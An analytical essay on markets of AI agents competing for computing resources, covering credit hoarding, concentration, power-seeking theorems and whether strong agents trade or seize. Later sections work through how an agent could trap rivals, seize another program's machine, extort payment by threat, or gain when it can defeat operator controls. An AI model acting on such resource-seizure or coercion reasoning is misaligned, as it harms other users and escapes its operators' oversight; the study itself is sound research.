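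In an open market, agents pay with money that outsiders accept. According to *Incentive Engineering*, the price of processor time follows the cost of adding processors only if the system is open and extensible, uses real currency, and has alert machine owners. On a single computer with no outside connections, currency circulates but only provides accounting information. Once the computer joins a network whose users pay real money, its owner can earn money by renting out idle time and may find it worthwhile to buy another machine.

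Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss whether markets of AI agents will be open or closed in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They call an agent economy permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They argue that a fully sealed one would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A fully permeable one that nobody planned would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy. They expect something close to this by default, a vast and highly permeable agent economy that arises by accident, though this is their paper's starting assumption and not something they measured.

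Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents as partial insulation, mainly to stop a crash among agents from spreading to people. Agents might still be able to exchange this currency for ordinary money, which would let them secure a budget for computing. The exchange would then strongly affect growth, because agents that can freely turn their earnings into money can pay for new hardware, and an operator that caps the exchange also caps how much hardware they can pay for. However, no single actor can set the permeability of the whole economy, because a company that restricts its own agents does not restrict anyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat this as a collective action problem.

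### Whether the market as a whole pursues anything

Nobody in the example chooses a total of 625 units. Each agent rents units to raise its own output, and each supplier adds units to make a profit. These participants pursue resources in the sense defined earlier, but that does not mean the market does.

The two agents together behave like a single buyer. At every price they rent what one agent producing 5√x would rent, and they stop when another unit is not worth the rent. An observer who saw only the totals could not tell this market from a controller. The resemblance depends on the agents in this example not renting more units when they get richer, as long as they have enough money to cover their rent. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, recount W. M. Gorman's proof that buyers' combined demand depends only on their total income if they all change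 their purchases in the same way when their incomes change, which most buyers do not do.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both sides of the question. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls wanting to model a financial market as a maximiser of expected utility because this would make its behaviour much simpler to predict, but he concluded that it could not be done. His essay *Why Subagents?* argues that an efficient market never makes a series of trades that returns it to where it started but poorer, so outsiders cannot drain money from it. Even so, the essay argues, no utility function describes the market's behaviour, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which outsiders cannot see.

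In a variant of an example from this dispute, Alice and Bob together own 60 peppers and 20 mushrooms. Alice ranks bundles by peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob by peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. An outsider offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms, and whoever owns nearly everything decides whether to accept. Alice would accept, because her score would rise from 72,000 to 144,000. Bob would refuse, because his score would fall from 24,000 to 12,000. The market's total holdings and the offer are the same in both cases, so no ranking of those holdings can explain both answers.

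Even a ranking that covers who owns what, as well as the totals, would have gaps. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers overall and Bob would have broken even. She could then have given him one of the peppers, leaving them both better off than they are after the vetoes.

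Nate Soares convinced Wentworth that such losses matter. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew his earlier view and argued that traders who can sign contracts will agree in advance to give up certain vetoes, because they all expect to gain. In harder cases, each trader agrees to give up a veto with some probability, chosen so that the bargain is fair to both. When no such gains remain, the group acts as if it had one utility function. Wentworth presents the argument as informal and acknowledges that it may fail if traders disagree about which offers are coming or how to split the gains.

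In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument considers only traders who veto whatever looks worse at the moment. Traders who foresee that the second offer will follow the first can therefore accept both, and do not need a single ranking to govern all their later choices.

Formal economics does not settle whether a market can be treated as a single agent. Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative agent exists only if people's utility is linear in what they receive, which rules out square roots, logarithms and most of the functions economists use. But they require the representative to have the same kind of preferences as the individuals, and to value the average holding correctly even when the goods are badly divided. A market that fails this test could still have another kind of utility function. The economics slides *Lecture 0* state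 that a representative agent can be constructed if markets are complete, meaning that traders can insure against every risk, though the distribution of wealth may still affect the outcome. The slides also describe complete markets as unrealistic.

Soares's argument is persuasive for traders who can foresee the offers and enforce contracts cheaply, but real markets only partly meet those conditions. Whether a market has a utility function makes little difference to growth, though. If it had one, the function would be a compromise among the traders' goals and would favour more machines only as far as the traders do. Suppliers will add units up to 625 in either case.

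*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* makes a different argument, that agents with different goals have reason to cooperate on the subgoals they share. As more agents join, fewer subgoals are useful to all of them, and the ones that remain tend to be useful for almost anything. In the data centre, better video compression doesn't help the search index, but a faster network helps the search index, the video encoder and the backup job. The essay suggests that such groups will favour things all their members can use without dividing them, such as administrator passwords, over things they would have to divide, such as money.

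The essay is deliberately vague and assumes that the agents' goals do not conflict. But programs that want the same processors conflict over how to divide them, whatever their goals are. The argument therefore applies better to enlarging a pool of resources than to dividing it. The example supports the argument about enlarging the pool, since both agents gain when new suppliers enter.

Programs that share an interest may not act on it. Suppose a faster network costs 10 and is worth 5 to each of the three programs. Together they would gain 5, but no program would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the other two pay. *Incentive Engineering* describes the same problem among programs that share a service and must keep it in memory between them. Each has an incentive to shirk as long as another will pay. Price also depends on supply, which qualifies the suggestion in *The Instrumental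 Convergence of Crowds* that goods useful to every agent should be highly priced. In the square-root example, processors are as useful to both agents after entry as before, yet their price falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

There are few observed cases. Hammond and colleagues mention a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that builds large structures without central coordination. In early 2025 they knew of no advanced AI agents that had formed a collective agent, and they called discussion of the possibility necessarily quite speculative.

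## When a bidder gains by holding more than it uses

In the markets described so far, each agent rented the units it could use and paid for them as it went. An agent can also save credits or take units it has no work for. Whether it gains by doing so depends partly on how the market allocates resources based on bids.

### Sharing a machine in proportion to bids

Under one simple rule, each agent gets a share of the machine's time equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. An agent that bids 10 credits when the others bid a total of 30 gets a quarter of the time. The price per unit is the sum of the bids divided by the number of units.

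Under this rule, we can calculate how far an agent is from being a price-taker. Suppose it bids b credits, the others bid B in total, and there are C units, so that it gets C·b/(b + B) of them. At the going price, one more credit would buy C/(b + B) units. But the extra credit also raises the price, so the agent gains only about C·B/(b + B)² units. The ratio of the second amount to the first is B/(b + B), which is the share of the machine that the other agents hold. For an extra credit, an agent with 1% of the machine therefore gains about 99% of the units it would gain at a fixed price, while an agent with half the machine gains about half.

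In *A Game-Theoretic Formulation of Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, Bredin, Maheswaran and colleagues (2000) worked out how agents should bid if they foresee this effect. Their agents are programs that move from machine to machine to complete a list of jobs. Each has a fixed budget, tries to finish as early as possible, and gains nothing from leftover money. An agent's best plan is to bid on each machine in proportion to the square root of the competing bids there.

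Suppose an agent has two jobs, each of which would take 10 seconds on an empty machine. Rivals bid 1 credit per second on the first machine and 4 on the second. With a budget of 80 credits, the agent does best to bid 1 on the first and 2 on the second, which completes the jobs in 50 seconds. If it spent the same budget bidding equally on both machines, or four times as much on the busier one, it would need about 53 seconds.

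Bredin and colleagues prove that when agents know future demand, exactly one set of positive bids is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own bid. Agents that keep adjusting to one another's latest bids rarely reach it, so in the proposed system each agent sends the machine a formula for its bids, and the machine computes the equilibrium. In a simulation with 100 machines, agents with larger budgets finished faster. When demand exceeded capacity, agents with below-average budgets got no service, presumably because an agent in this model bids nothing if it expects its later jobs to use up its whole budget.

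### Saving for a round that matters more

An agent that bids low on an early job to pay for a later one is saving. In an invented example, two agents share 100 units a round in proportion to their bids. One agent receives 10 credits each round and can carry over any it doesn't spend. A unit is worth 1 point to it in the first round and 3 points in the second, after which credits are worthless. Its rival always bids 10 credits.

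| Plan | Bids | Units received | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend credits as they arrive | 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 200 |
| Save about half | 4.6 and 15.4 | 31.7 and 60.6 | 213 |
| Save everything | 0 and 20 | 0 and 66.7 | 200 |

The best plan is to save about 5.4 credits. The agent then gets about 92 units instead of 100, but more of them arrive when they are worth 3 points. Saving all 10 credits gains nothing, because the agent pushes up the price of the units it wants most. A price-taker, which ignores its own effect on the price, would still save all 10. A unit then costs 0.1 in the first round and 0.3 in the second, so a credit seems to buy 10 points' worth in either round, and the price-taker sees no gain from saving less.

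If a unit is worth the same in both rounds, the agent does best to bid 10 each time. If credits expire after each round, the agent cannot save them.

The effect on the rival depends on how much it values units in each round. If units are worth 1 point to it in both rounds, the agent's saving raises the rival's value from 100 to about 108, because the rival gains more units in the first round than it loses in the second. But if the rival also values units at 1 and then 3, its value falls from 200 to about 187, and the agent gains exactly what the rival loses. The rival would then do better to save as well. If both agents save 5 credits, each gets 50 units in each round and a value of 200, the same as if neither had saved. But if either one went back to bidding 10 and 10 while the other kept saving, its value would fall to about 187.

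An agent that saves for this reason spends its savings when the need arrives. If the value of a unit alternated between 1 and 3 for a hundred rounds, the agent would save 5.4 credits in every odd round and spend them in the next, so its balance would never go above 5.4.

An agent that cannot predict which rounds will be important might keep a permanent reserve, but each added credit helps less than the last. If the rival bids 10 credits, the agent gets 91 units by bidding 100 credits and 95 units by bidding 200.

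For the balance to keep growing, either saved credits must earn a return or the agent's needs must grow. Suppose units are worth the same in both rounds but saved credits earn 20% interest. The agent then saves about 0.8 credits instead of none. If it could reinvest the return round after round, agents that saved at different rates would become increasingly unequal in wealth. Now suppose instead that the agent's needs grow, so that a unit is worth 1 in the first round, 3 in the second and 9 in the third. The best bids are about 0.5, 8.1 and 21.4. The balance rises to 9.5 credits and then to 11.4 before the agent spends it all in the last round. In this case, the balance would keep rising only if later rounds kept becoming more important.

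### How working systems treated unspent credits

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a market for idle time on a network of workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time, typically a minute long. As in Miller and Drexler's design, the winner paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if it had no competitor. It got the whole machine for that slice and could keep it longer by paying the going price.

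A large program in Spawn could split into a tree of subtasks, with a manager at each branch. The user at the root supplied funds at a steady rate, and each manager divided what it received among the subtasks below it. A manager could also keep some funds for its own future use, but it could not create or destroy funds. Users could earn funds by selling time on their own workstations, and administrators could grant more funds to users whose work needed them.

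Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with simulations that can use any number of machines. Spawn itself used about 10% of the computing power, mostly for detailed logging and for loading programs from a single file server. Programs got machine time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three programs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 got time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With 36 machines and funding of 10:5:1, the ratio was 12.11:4.68:1, so the richest program got more than its proportional share.

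On six real machines that received a total of 6 cents a second, the price settled at just under 1 cent a second per machine, as expected if the programs spend everything. A program that arrived later with 70% of the funding took about 60% of the machines. It kept that share until about 200 seconds after its funding stopped, presumably by spending what it had left.

In the tests of how fairly Spawn divided time, each subtask bid all the funds it had, so the results show how well funding buys machine time but give no evidence on what a program with a reason to save would do. Balances still built up, because a bidder that lost an auction kept its funds and could bid more in the next one. Waldspurger and colleagues examined this effect in a single repeated auction with three bidders, who received $1, $2 and $3 per round. The price averaged $6 but fluctuated between $3 and $8. Bidders in this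 test raised their bids steadily until they won, much as *Incentive Engineering* had proposed.

Because of these swings, Waldspurger and colleagues suggested dropping the auctions and dividing each machine in direct proportion to funding. An agent would then build up a balance only by choosing to bid less than it had, whereas in Spawn's auctions it could build one up just because it kept losing.

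Recent proposals for sharing public resources use credits that circulate. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes drivers who bid tokens, called karma, for a fast lane on a motorway. Users cannot trade the tokens. The highest bidders get the lane and pay the lowest winning bid, and at the end of each day the system divides all the payments among the users. The average balance therefore stays constant, and a driver who leaves the fast lane to others today has more tokens for a day when the trip is urgent.

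A two-day example shows when a driver should save a token. Each driver has one token, the lane holds half of the drivers, and each trip is equally likely to be urgent or ordinary. For a driver whose first trip is ordinary, waiting is least attractive when nobody else bids on the first day and everybody bids on the second. Using the token on the first day then guarantees a place, while saving it gives a half chance of a place on the second. If a place is worth 1 on an ordinary trip and 5 on an urgent one, its average value on the second day is 3, so saving the token is worth 1.5 and the driver should wait. In general, waiting is best whatever the others do if a place is worth more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on an ordinary one.

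Elokda and colleagues also prove that in an equilibrium with one resource, each user's long-run average use equals its fair share. Saving then changes when a user gets the resource, but not how much it gets overall. The result assumes a large population in which no single user moves the price, and requires every user to spend as much as it receives.

Some users may never need to spend all the tokens they receive. Suppose the system pays each user 10 tokens a day, and a few users want only an unpopular lane that costs 4. They always get that lane and still gain 6 tokens a day. Elokda and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist in such a case. These users collect more and more of the system's tokens, and everyone's bids keep falling because fewer tokens remain in circulation. The users are saving, and tokens become concentrated in their hands, but they do not set out to do this. The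 extra tokens also get them no more road space unless they later find a use for them.

Unspent credits can even help a market. In a scrip system, agents earn an artificial currency by performing services for one another. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, found that welfare rises with the money supply until a "monetary crash", when money is worth so little that nobody will work for it. Hoarders generally lower welfare, but they also help prevent these crashes, presumably because they take money out of circulation. In a later paper with the same main title, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) show that welfare depends on the ratio of money to agents, which should be just below the level that causes a crash. An operator that discourages hoarding may therefore have to issue less money.

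### What it costs to limit balances

Operators can limit saving by letting credits expire, capping balances or taxing them. Telescript, an early system for mobile programs, gave each program permits that weakened over time and as the program moved around the network. *Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes a market in which researchers bid virtual currency for time on a shared network of small sensors. The market taxed savings because some people used the network far more than others. It also shared out its auction proceeds so that idle users could build up credit for a while.

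The two-round example illustrates the costs. In the table, each unit is worth 1 point to the rival in both rounds. In the last row, both agents start with 10 credits, then split the first round's payments equally instead of receiving a new grant.

| Rule | Credits the agent saves | Agent's value | Rival's value | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits expire | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Cap of 3 on savings | 3 | 210.7 | 102.3 | 313 |
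| 20% tax on savings | 4.7 | 208.4 | 107.4 | 315.8 |
| No limit | 5.4 | 213.4 | 107.7 | 321.1 |
| Payments shared equally | 8.5 | 226.8 | 115.5 | 342.3 |

Expiry loses the most points here, because the agent cannot shift its spending to the round in which it produces more. Sharing the payments keeps the number of credits fixed, so the agent's savings do not raise the price it pays in the second round, and this encourages it to save. No rule comes close to the 400 points a controller could reach by giving the agent every unit in the second round.

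If the rival also valued units at 1 and then 3, the combined value would be 400 under every rule, and limits on saving would only change how the two agents divide it. An operator therefore needs to know whether its users' busy periods coincide to predict how much a limit will reduce the combined value.

The case for a limit is stronger over many rounds. With no limit, an agent that does nothing for 20 rounds has 210 credits in the next, enough to win 95 of the 100 units against a rival that bids 10. Under the cap, it has 13 credits and wins 57 units. A 20% tax has a similar effect without a fixed ceiling, since an agent that receives 10 credits a round and never spends any can carry over at most 40. Elokda and colleagues mention that a karma system could similarly stop paying karma to users once their balance reaches a maximum, though this makes the system harder to analyse.

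### Buying units to keep them from rivals

Even with limits on credits, an agent can take more machine time than it can use. It may gain from doing so if it also competes with the other bidders outside the market. Suppose two companies sell the same service and share 100 units of machine time in proportion to their bids. The first has work for 40 units. The second bids 10 credits, and with each unit it gets, it wins customers worth half a credit from the first.

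The first company needs to bid 6.7 credits to get its 40 units. A 41st unit would cost it about 0.28 credits more, which is less than the half credit it would save by keeping that unit from its rival. Its best bid is therefore about 12.4 credits for 55 units, 15 of which it leaves idle. The extra units cost it 5.7 credits and save it 7.6. This hoarding leaves the rival with 45 units instead of 60. If each unit the rival held cost the company only a quarter of a credit, the company would buy no idle units.

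Such a strategy needs a fixed or restricted pool, because otherwise the company would have to buy up everything that new suppliers offered.

Bidders can also gain by competing less. Spawn let a program name users and groups as friendly, and Spawn's auctions ignored friendly bids when setting the price. This was meant to stop a program's own subtasks from bidding against one another. But separate users who named each other as friendly could presumably have kept prices down in the same way.

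### When this round's purchases are next round's property

In the markets described so far, each round starts with the same pool for sale. If agents keep what they buy and can sell it later, an advantage in one round carries over to the next. *Equilibrium Dynamics in Market Games with Exchangeable and Divisible Resources* (Correa, Harks and colleagues, 2024) studies a market of this kind. In every round, the players offer for sale what they hold from the previous round and bid on each resource, again receiving shares in proportion to their bids. They have no budget limits. They account for their effect on prices but consider only the current round.

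In the paper's example, a full resource is worth 2 to the stronger player and 1 to the weaker one. The stronger player starts with a quarter of one resource. With these values, the equilibrium conditions imply that the ratio of the stronger player's holding to the weaker player's doubles every round, from 1:3 to 2:3, then 4:3 and 8:3. The stronger player therefore holds two fifths of the resource after the first round, more than 99% after ten rounds, and all of it in the limit.

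This is concentration without expansion or saving. The outcome is efficient because the resource ends up with the player that values it most. The weaker player does not lose, since over all the rounds it receives about 0.98 for three quarters of a resource that it valued at 0.75. Correa and colleagues prove more generally that the total value converges to the maximum attainable. A player whose holdings shrink still ends up better off, because it earns at least as much from its sales as it loses in use.

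The one exception is a player that owns all of a resource at the start. It keeps the resource forever, even if others value it more, because whatever it bids comes back to it and it can therefore outbid anyone at no cost. In the example, the stronger player overtakes the weaker one in seven rounds if the weaker one starts with 99% of the resource, but never gets any of it if the weaker one starts with 100%.

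One player takes everything in the example because each unit is worth as much to it as the one before. If extra units add less and less, as they did for the agents with square-root outputs, the shares settle where an extra unit is worth the same to both. The theorem requires the first unit to have a finite value, so the square roots would need a small adjustment. The two agents would then end up with about 36 and 64 units out of 100, whatever they held at the start, unless one started with all of them.

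### Whether one owner would replace the market

Companies today also stop growing at some size, partly because large organisations are hard to run. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove much of this limit. Large firms already have an advantage in many industries, because fixed costs are high or because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, since employees have their own goals and do not always share what they know. If copies of one AGI did all the work and served the same chief executive, most of these coordination costs would disappear. Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AGI should not control the whole economy.

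Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies. Suppose one company owns all the processors and sells their time to another, which alone sells a search service. Customers buy 12 − p searches at a price of p, and production costs nothing. If each company maximises its own profit, the processor owner charges 6 per search and the search company charges its customers 9. They sell 3 searches and earn 27 between them. A merged company would charge 6, sell 6 searches and earn 36. Customers and owners both gain because one part of the company no longer adds a profit margin to what it charges the other.

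The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGI that reliably does what its owner intends, but he raised several objections in the comments below the post. He argued that it would not hold for a collection of specialised AI services, each built for its own task, because their aims could still conflict. Eric Drexler, the co-author of *Markets and Computation*, expects AI to develop in that form. Shah also pointed out that communication takes effort even when goals are shared. In his experience, the difficulty in large companies was that the overall plan was too large and complex for even its supporters to understand.

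Wei Dai answered that such a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with their own accounts, and step in only where coordination brought a gain. The divisions would charge each other efficient prices instead of profitable ones. Shah replied that the company would then lose the information gained from seeing which competing firms succeed, though he guessed this loss would be small. He also came to agree that conflicts of interest are a much larger problem than the others. Wei Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

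If Wei Dai is right, a market for computing could turn into a central controller without anyone designing one. The merged company would use internal prices to divide its resources, and the argument about controllers would apply to the company as a whole. This requires only that larger owners keep outperforming smaller ones, even if no single purchase is aimed at controlling the market.

Shah expected the law to prevent companies from merging to this extent, and thought the greater danger was a government that no longer answered to its people. Wei Dai replied that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, so once merging became efficient, competition between countries would start to favour it. Shah doubted that countries compete on efficiency as firms do, because a country with a less efficient economy does not disappear. Wei Dai granted this, but thought such countries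 would fall behind in resources and bargaining power. He also acknowledged, as a precedent against his own reasoning, that many intellectuals had once concluded from theory that central planning would outperform markets.

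## Whether agents with different goals want each other's resources

Agents with unrelated goals may want each other's resources, because processors and credits help with almost any goal. But they lack the reason that competing companies have to obstruct each other. A company that buys idle machine time to keep it from a rival gains because both companies want the same customers.

### A measure of power

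Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and every possible goal is a different set of rewards. The POWER of a state, which they write in capitals, is the average reward per step that an agent starting there could get over many goals if it acted optimally for each one:

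POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula leaves out because the agent is already there. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

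Suppose a program can be in three states: searching, encoding video, or switched off. While it is on, it can move to any of the three at each step, but once off it stays off. Nobody knows its goal, so each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A program that is off can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A program that is on can go to whichever state has the highest reward and stay there. The highest of three random rewards averages 3/4, so being on has a POWER of 0.75 and being off has a POWER of 0.5. Adding a fourth state to choose from would raise the POWER of being on only to 0.8, because each new option is less likely to be the best one.

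The theorem does not require random rewards. Any three different rewards, say 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Two of these give the 9 to the off state, which makes switching off best, and the other four make staying on best. This follows from a symmetry: swapping the labels "off" and "searching" turns the only outcome of switching off into one of the outcomes available to a running program, which can also choose encoding. In the paper's terms, the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. Swapping the two labels therefore turns every assignment of rewards that favours switching off into one that favours staying on.

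Turner and colleagues prove that whenever one action's long-run outcomes contain a copy of another's, at least as many relabellings of any goal favour the first action as favour the second. (This version of the theorem is for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It also requires that the two sets share no states with the agent's other long-run outcomes.)

Extra processors usually let a program do everything it could do before and more, so the same reasoning suggests that having them is better for most goals. This doesn't imply that the program takes them from anyone, since the program in the example keeps its options open just by staying on. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

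Thorstad argues that this gap matters for the claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps explain why an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but it gives little reason to think that agents would want to. An agent that keeps its options open might use them for something else, such as saving whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering others can close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to make deals with.

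He then objects to the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. With five such states in the example instead of one, Dreamland contains the best state in five-sevenths of the relabellings, so by the same argument most goals would lead the program to enter Dreamland. If so, designers could easily avoid the danger. A sophisticated agent might instead regard all five states as much the same as being off, but then counting states does not predict what it will do, and the original argument fails too.

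Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what relabelled versions of that goal would favour. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The objection is strongest for an agent like a data-centre scheduler, whose operators write its objective and can work out directly what another processor is worth to it. It is weaker for agents whose goals result from a training process that nobody fully controls.

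### Two agents on one map

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, report experiments that extend POWER to two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learns slowly, so it first finds its best policy for each of many goals while the AI agent moves at random. Those policies then stay fixed while the AI agent, which learns fast, finds the best response to each one. Harris and Suo then calculate both agents' POWER, with the human agent still using policies that suited a world without a capable opponent.

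This set-up separates the agents' final goals from their instrumental ones. Harris and Suo compare final goals using the correlation between the agents' rewards, and instrumental goals using the correlation between their POWER across all the positions they could occupy. A correlation of 1 means the agents value the same positions, and a negative correlation means positions good for one tend to be bad for the other.

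The first grid had three by three cells, which gives 81 pairs of positions. When the agents had identical rewards, their POWER was identical too. The slow learner did slightly better when it was in a corner and the fast learner was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), presumably because the fast learner made better use of the freedom to move. When the agents' rewards were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. The slow learner now did best in the centre with the fast learner in a corner. The fast learner also did better in the centre, but the slow learner's position hardly affected how well it did.

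One experiment tested how much agreement would remove the conflict by giving the agents identical rewards some of the time and unrelated rewards otherwise. The correlation between their POWER reached zero when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

The agents could pass through each other on this grid, so neither could keep the other out of a cell. The conflict came from the rewards, which the experimenters assigned to pairs of positions. When one agent moved, the other faced new rewards on every cell it could reach. Each agent's success therefore depended on where the other was, even though their goals were statistically unrelated. If rewards had depended only on an agent's own cell, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation would have been zero. The result therefore applies to agents that affect each other's success, as programs do when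 they slow each other down on a shared network, and not to agents that merely have different goals.

The later experiments used a maze of 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. In half of these experiments, the agents could no longer occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
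| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Two agents side by side now blocked each other's next step, so both preferred to stay apart. In one position next to the fast learner, for example, the slow learner's POWER dropped from 0.680 to 0.640. The rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse, because the fast learner could trap the slow one in a dead-end corridor. The fast learner's POWER was highest when it was two steps from closing the exit with the slow learner inside. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above 0.9.

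The size of the map seems to matter less. The correlation stayed negative on the larger map, a maze, but its layout also differs from that of the small grid, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Harris and Suo describe their findings as examples, not a systematic investigation. The slow learner also could not adapt, which limits what the experiments imply for markets, where a bidder that kept losing would probably change its bids.

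### What a market adds

How much agents conflict also depends on whether one agent's gain must be another's loss. Earlier work on POWER started from the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will "fight over resources", in the words of Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. In a game, a player's POWER is what it could get by changing its own action while the other players' actions stay the same. Stavrianos studied constant-sum games, in which the players' winnings always add up to the same total.

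Suppose two agents share 100 units in proportion to their bids, and each can bid up to 10 credits that are worthless afterwards. If both bid 5, either could get about 67 units by raising its own bid to 10. The amounts each could get therefore add up to about 133, although only 100 units exist. If both bid 10, each has 50 units and can't get more by changing its own bid, so these amounts add up to 100. At this equilibrium, one agent can become more powerful only if the other becomes less so.

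The follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, contrasts this with games in which all players receive the same payoff, where power is not scarce in the relevant sense. It offers only a hypothesis about games between these two extremes, which include most markets. In the square-root example, the two agents compete for a fixed pool, but both gain when new suppliers enter.

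All these results describe agents that choose the best action for a goal, which trained programs may not do. Turner later warned against saying that reward "incentivizes" behaviour, in a note on his site's copy of Stavrianos's article. He wrote that in training, reward often acts more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system.

The maze has no prices, no ownership and no voluntary exchange. An agent that wants a junction walks to it, and the other cannot pay it to move. Suppose the fast learner gains 3 points by blocking the corridor and the trapped slow learner loses 8. If the agents could make binding payments, the slow learner would pay between 3 and 8 to get out. The blockade would end, but the fast learner would have reason to look for more corridors to block. If the slow learner owned a right of way, the fast learner would have to pay it at least 8 to block the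 corridor, and would have no reason to do so for a gain of 3.

Agents can want each other's resources even when each owns its share. Suppose that in the square-root example the weaker agent owns 36 units and the stronger agent owns 64. The stronger agent's output would rise from 32 to 40 if it had all 100 units, so the weaker agent's units are worth 8 to it. The weaker agent produces 18 with those units and will not sell them for 8. The stronger agent would still gain by seizing them if the effort reduced its output by less than 8, even though combined output would fall from 50 to 40.

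### Trade against seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force or other means. They contrast this with two more hopeful views. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical.

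The conclusion of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is hard to dispute for an agent that always picks its best plan, but it does not establish how often the best plan is to seize resources. Their model cannot be used to answer this because only one agent in it optimises. Everyone else is part of a region that responds to the agent's actions by fixed rules, so an owner cannot bargain or install locks in anticipation of theft.

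Hall's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that an agent can gain from trading even with one that is worse at everything. Suppose a strong program can run 12 batches of searches or encode 6 videos an hour on its machine, while a weak program can run 4 batches or encode 4 videos. The strong program needs 4 videos an hour and otherwise wants searches. The weak program wants only searches. In the time it takes to encode one video, the strong program could run 2 batches of searches and the weak program only 1, so both gain if the weak program sells 4 videos for 6 batches.

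| Arrangement | Strong program gets | Weak program gets |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 4 videos and 4 batches | 4 batches |
| Trade | 4 videos and 6 batches | 6 batches |
| Seizure of the weak program's machine | 4 videos and 16 batches | Nothing |

Both programs do better with trade than with no contact, as Hall expected. But the strong program gains five times as much by going from trade to seizure as it does by going from no contact to trade. Comparative advantage implies that the strong program gains by trading with the weak one, but not that it gains more than it would by taking the weak program's machine.

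The figure of 16 assumes that the strong program can run the seized machine as well as its own. If the machine works only with the weak program's software or passwords, the strong program gains nothing by seizing it and does better by trading. Land and raw energy are useful to whoever takes them, while skills and private information are much harder to seize.

The figure also holds only if nobody punishes the theft. If an operator shuts down any thief it catches, leaving it with nothing for the hour, the strong program does better to trade when more than five thieves in eight are caught. That threshold counts only the searches, and the strong program would lose its 4 videos as well. Other owners can also punish a thief by refusing to deal with it. If the strong program gets more than 10 batches an hour from them and they all refuse, it loses more than it gains by seizing resources.

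These deterrents work only if someone can catch or exclude the thief. They don't deter an agent that can defeat the operator or take every machine at once. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how power is distributed. Among programs of similar strength on well-run machines, trade is more likely than theft, because a program would have to break the operator's controls to take another's processor. This does not support the stronger claim that intelligence itself makes agents ethical. The strong program in the example is just as intelligent when it steals, and trade is the better choice only because of the penalties others impose for theft.

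An agent can also profit from the threat of seizure without carrying it out. In the square-root example, the stronger agent would gain 8 from seizure and the weaker one would lose 18. If the threat is credible, the weaker agent is better off paying 10 and keeping its units. This would leave it worse off than if the two had never met, even though the payment would look voluntary to an observer.

### What power predicts for a small bidder

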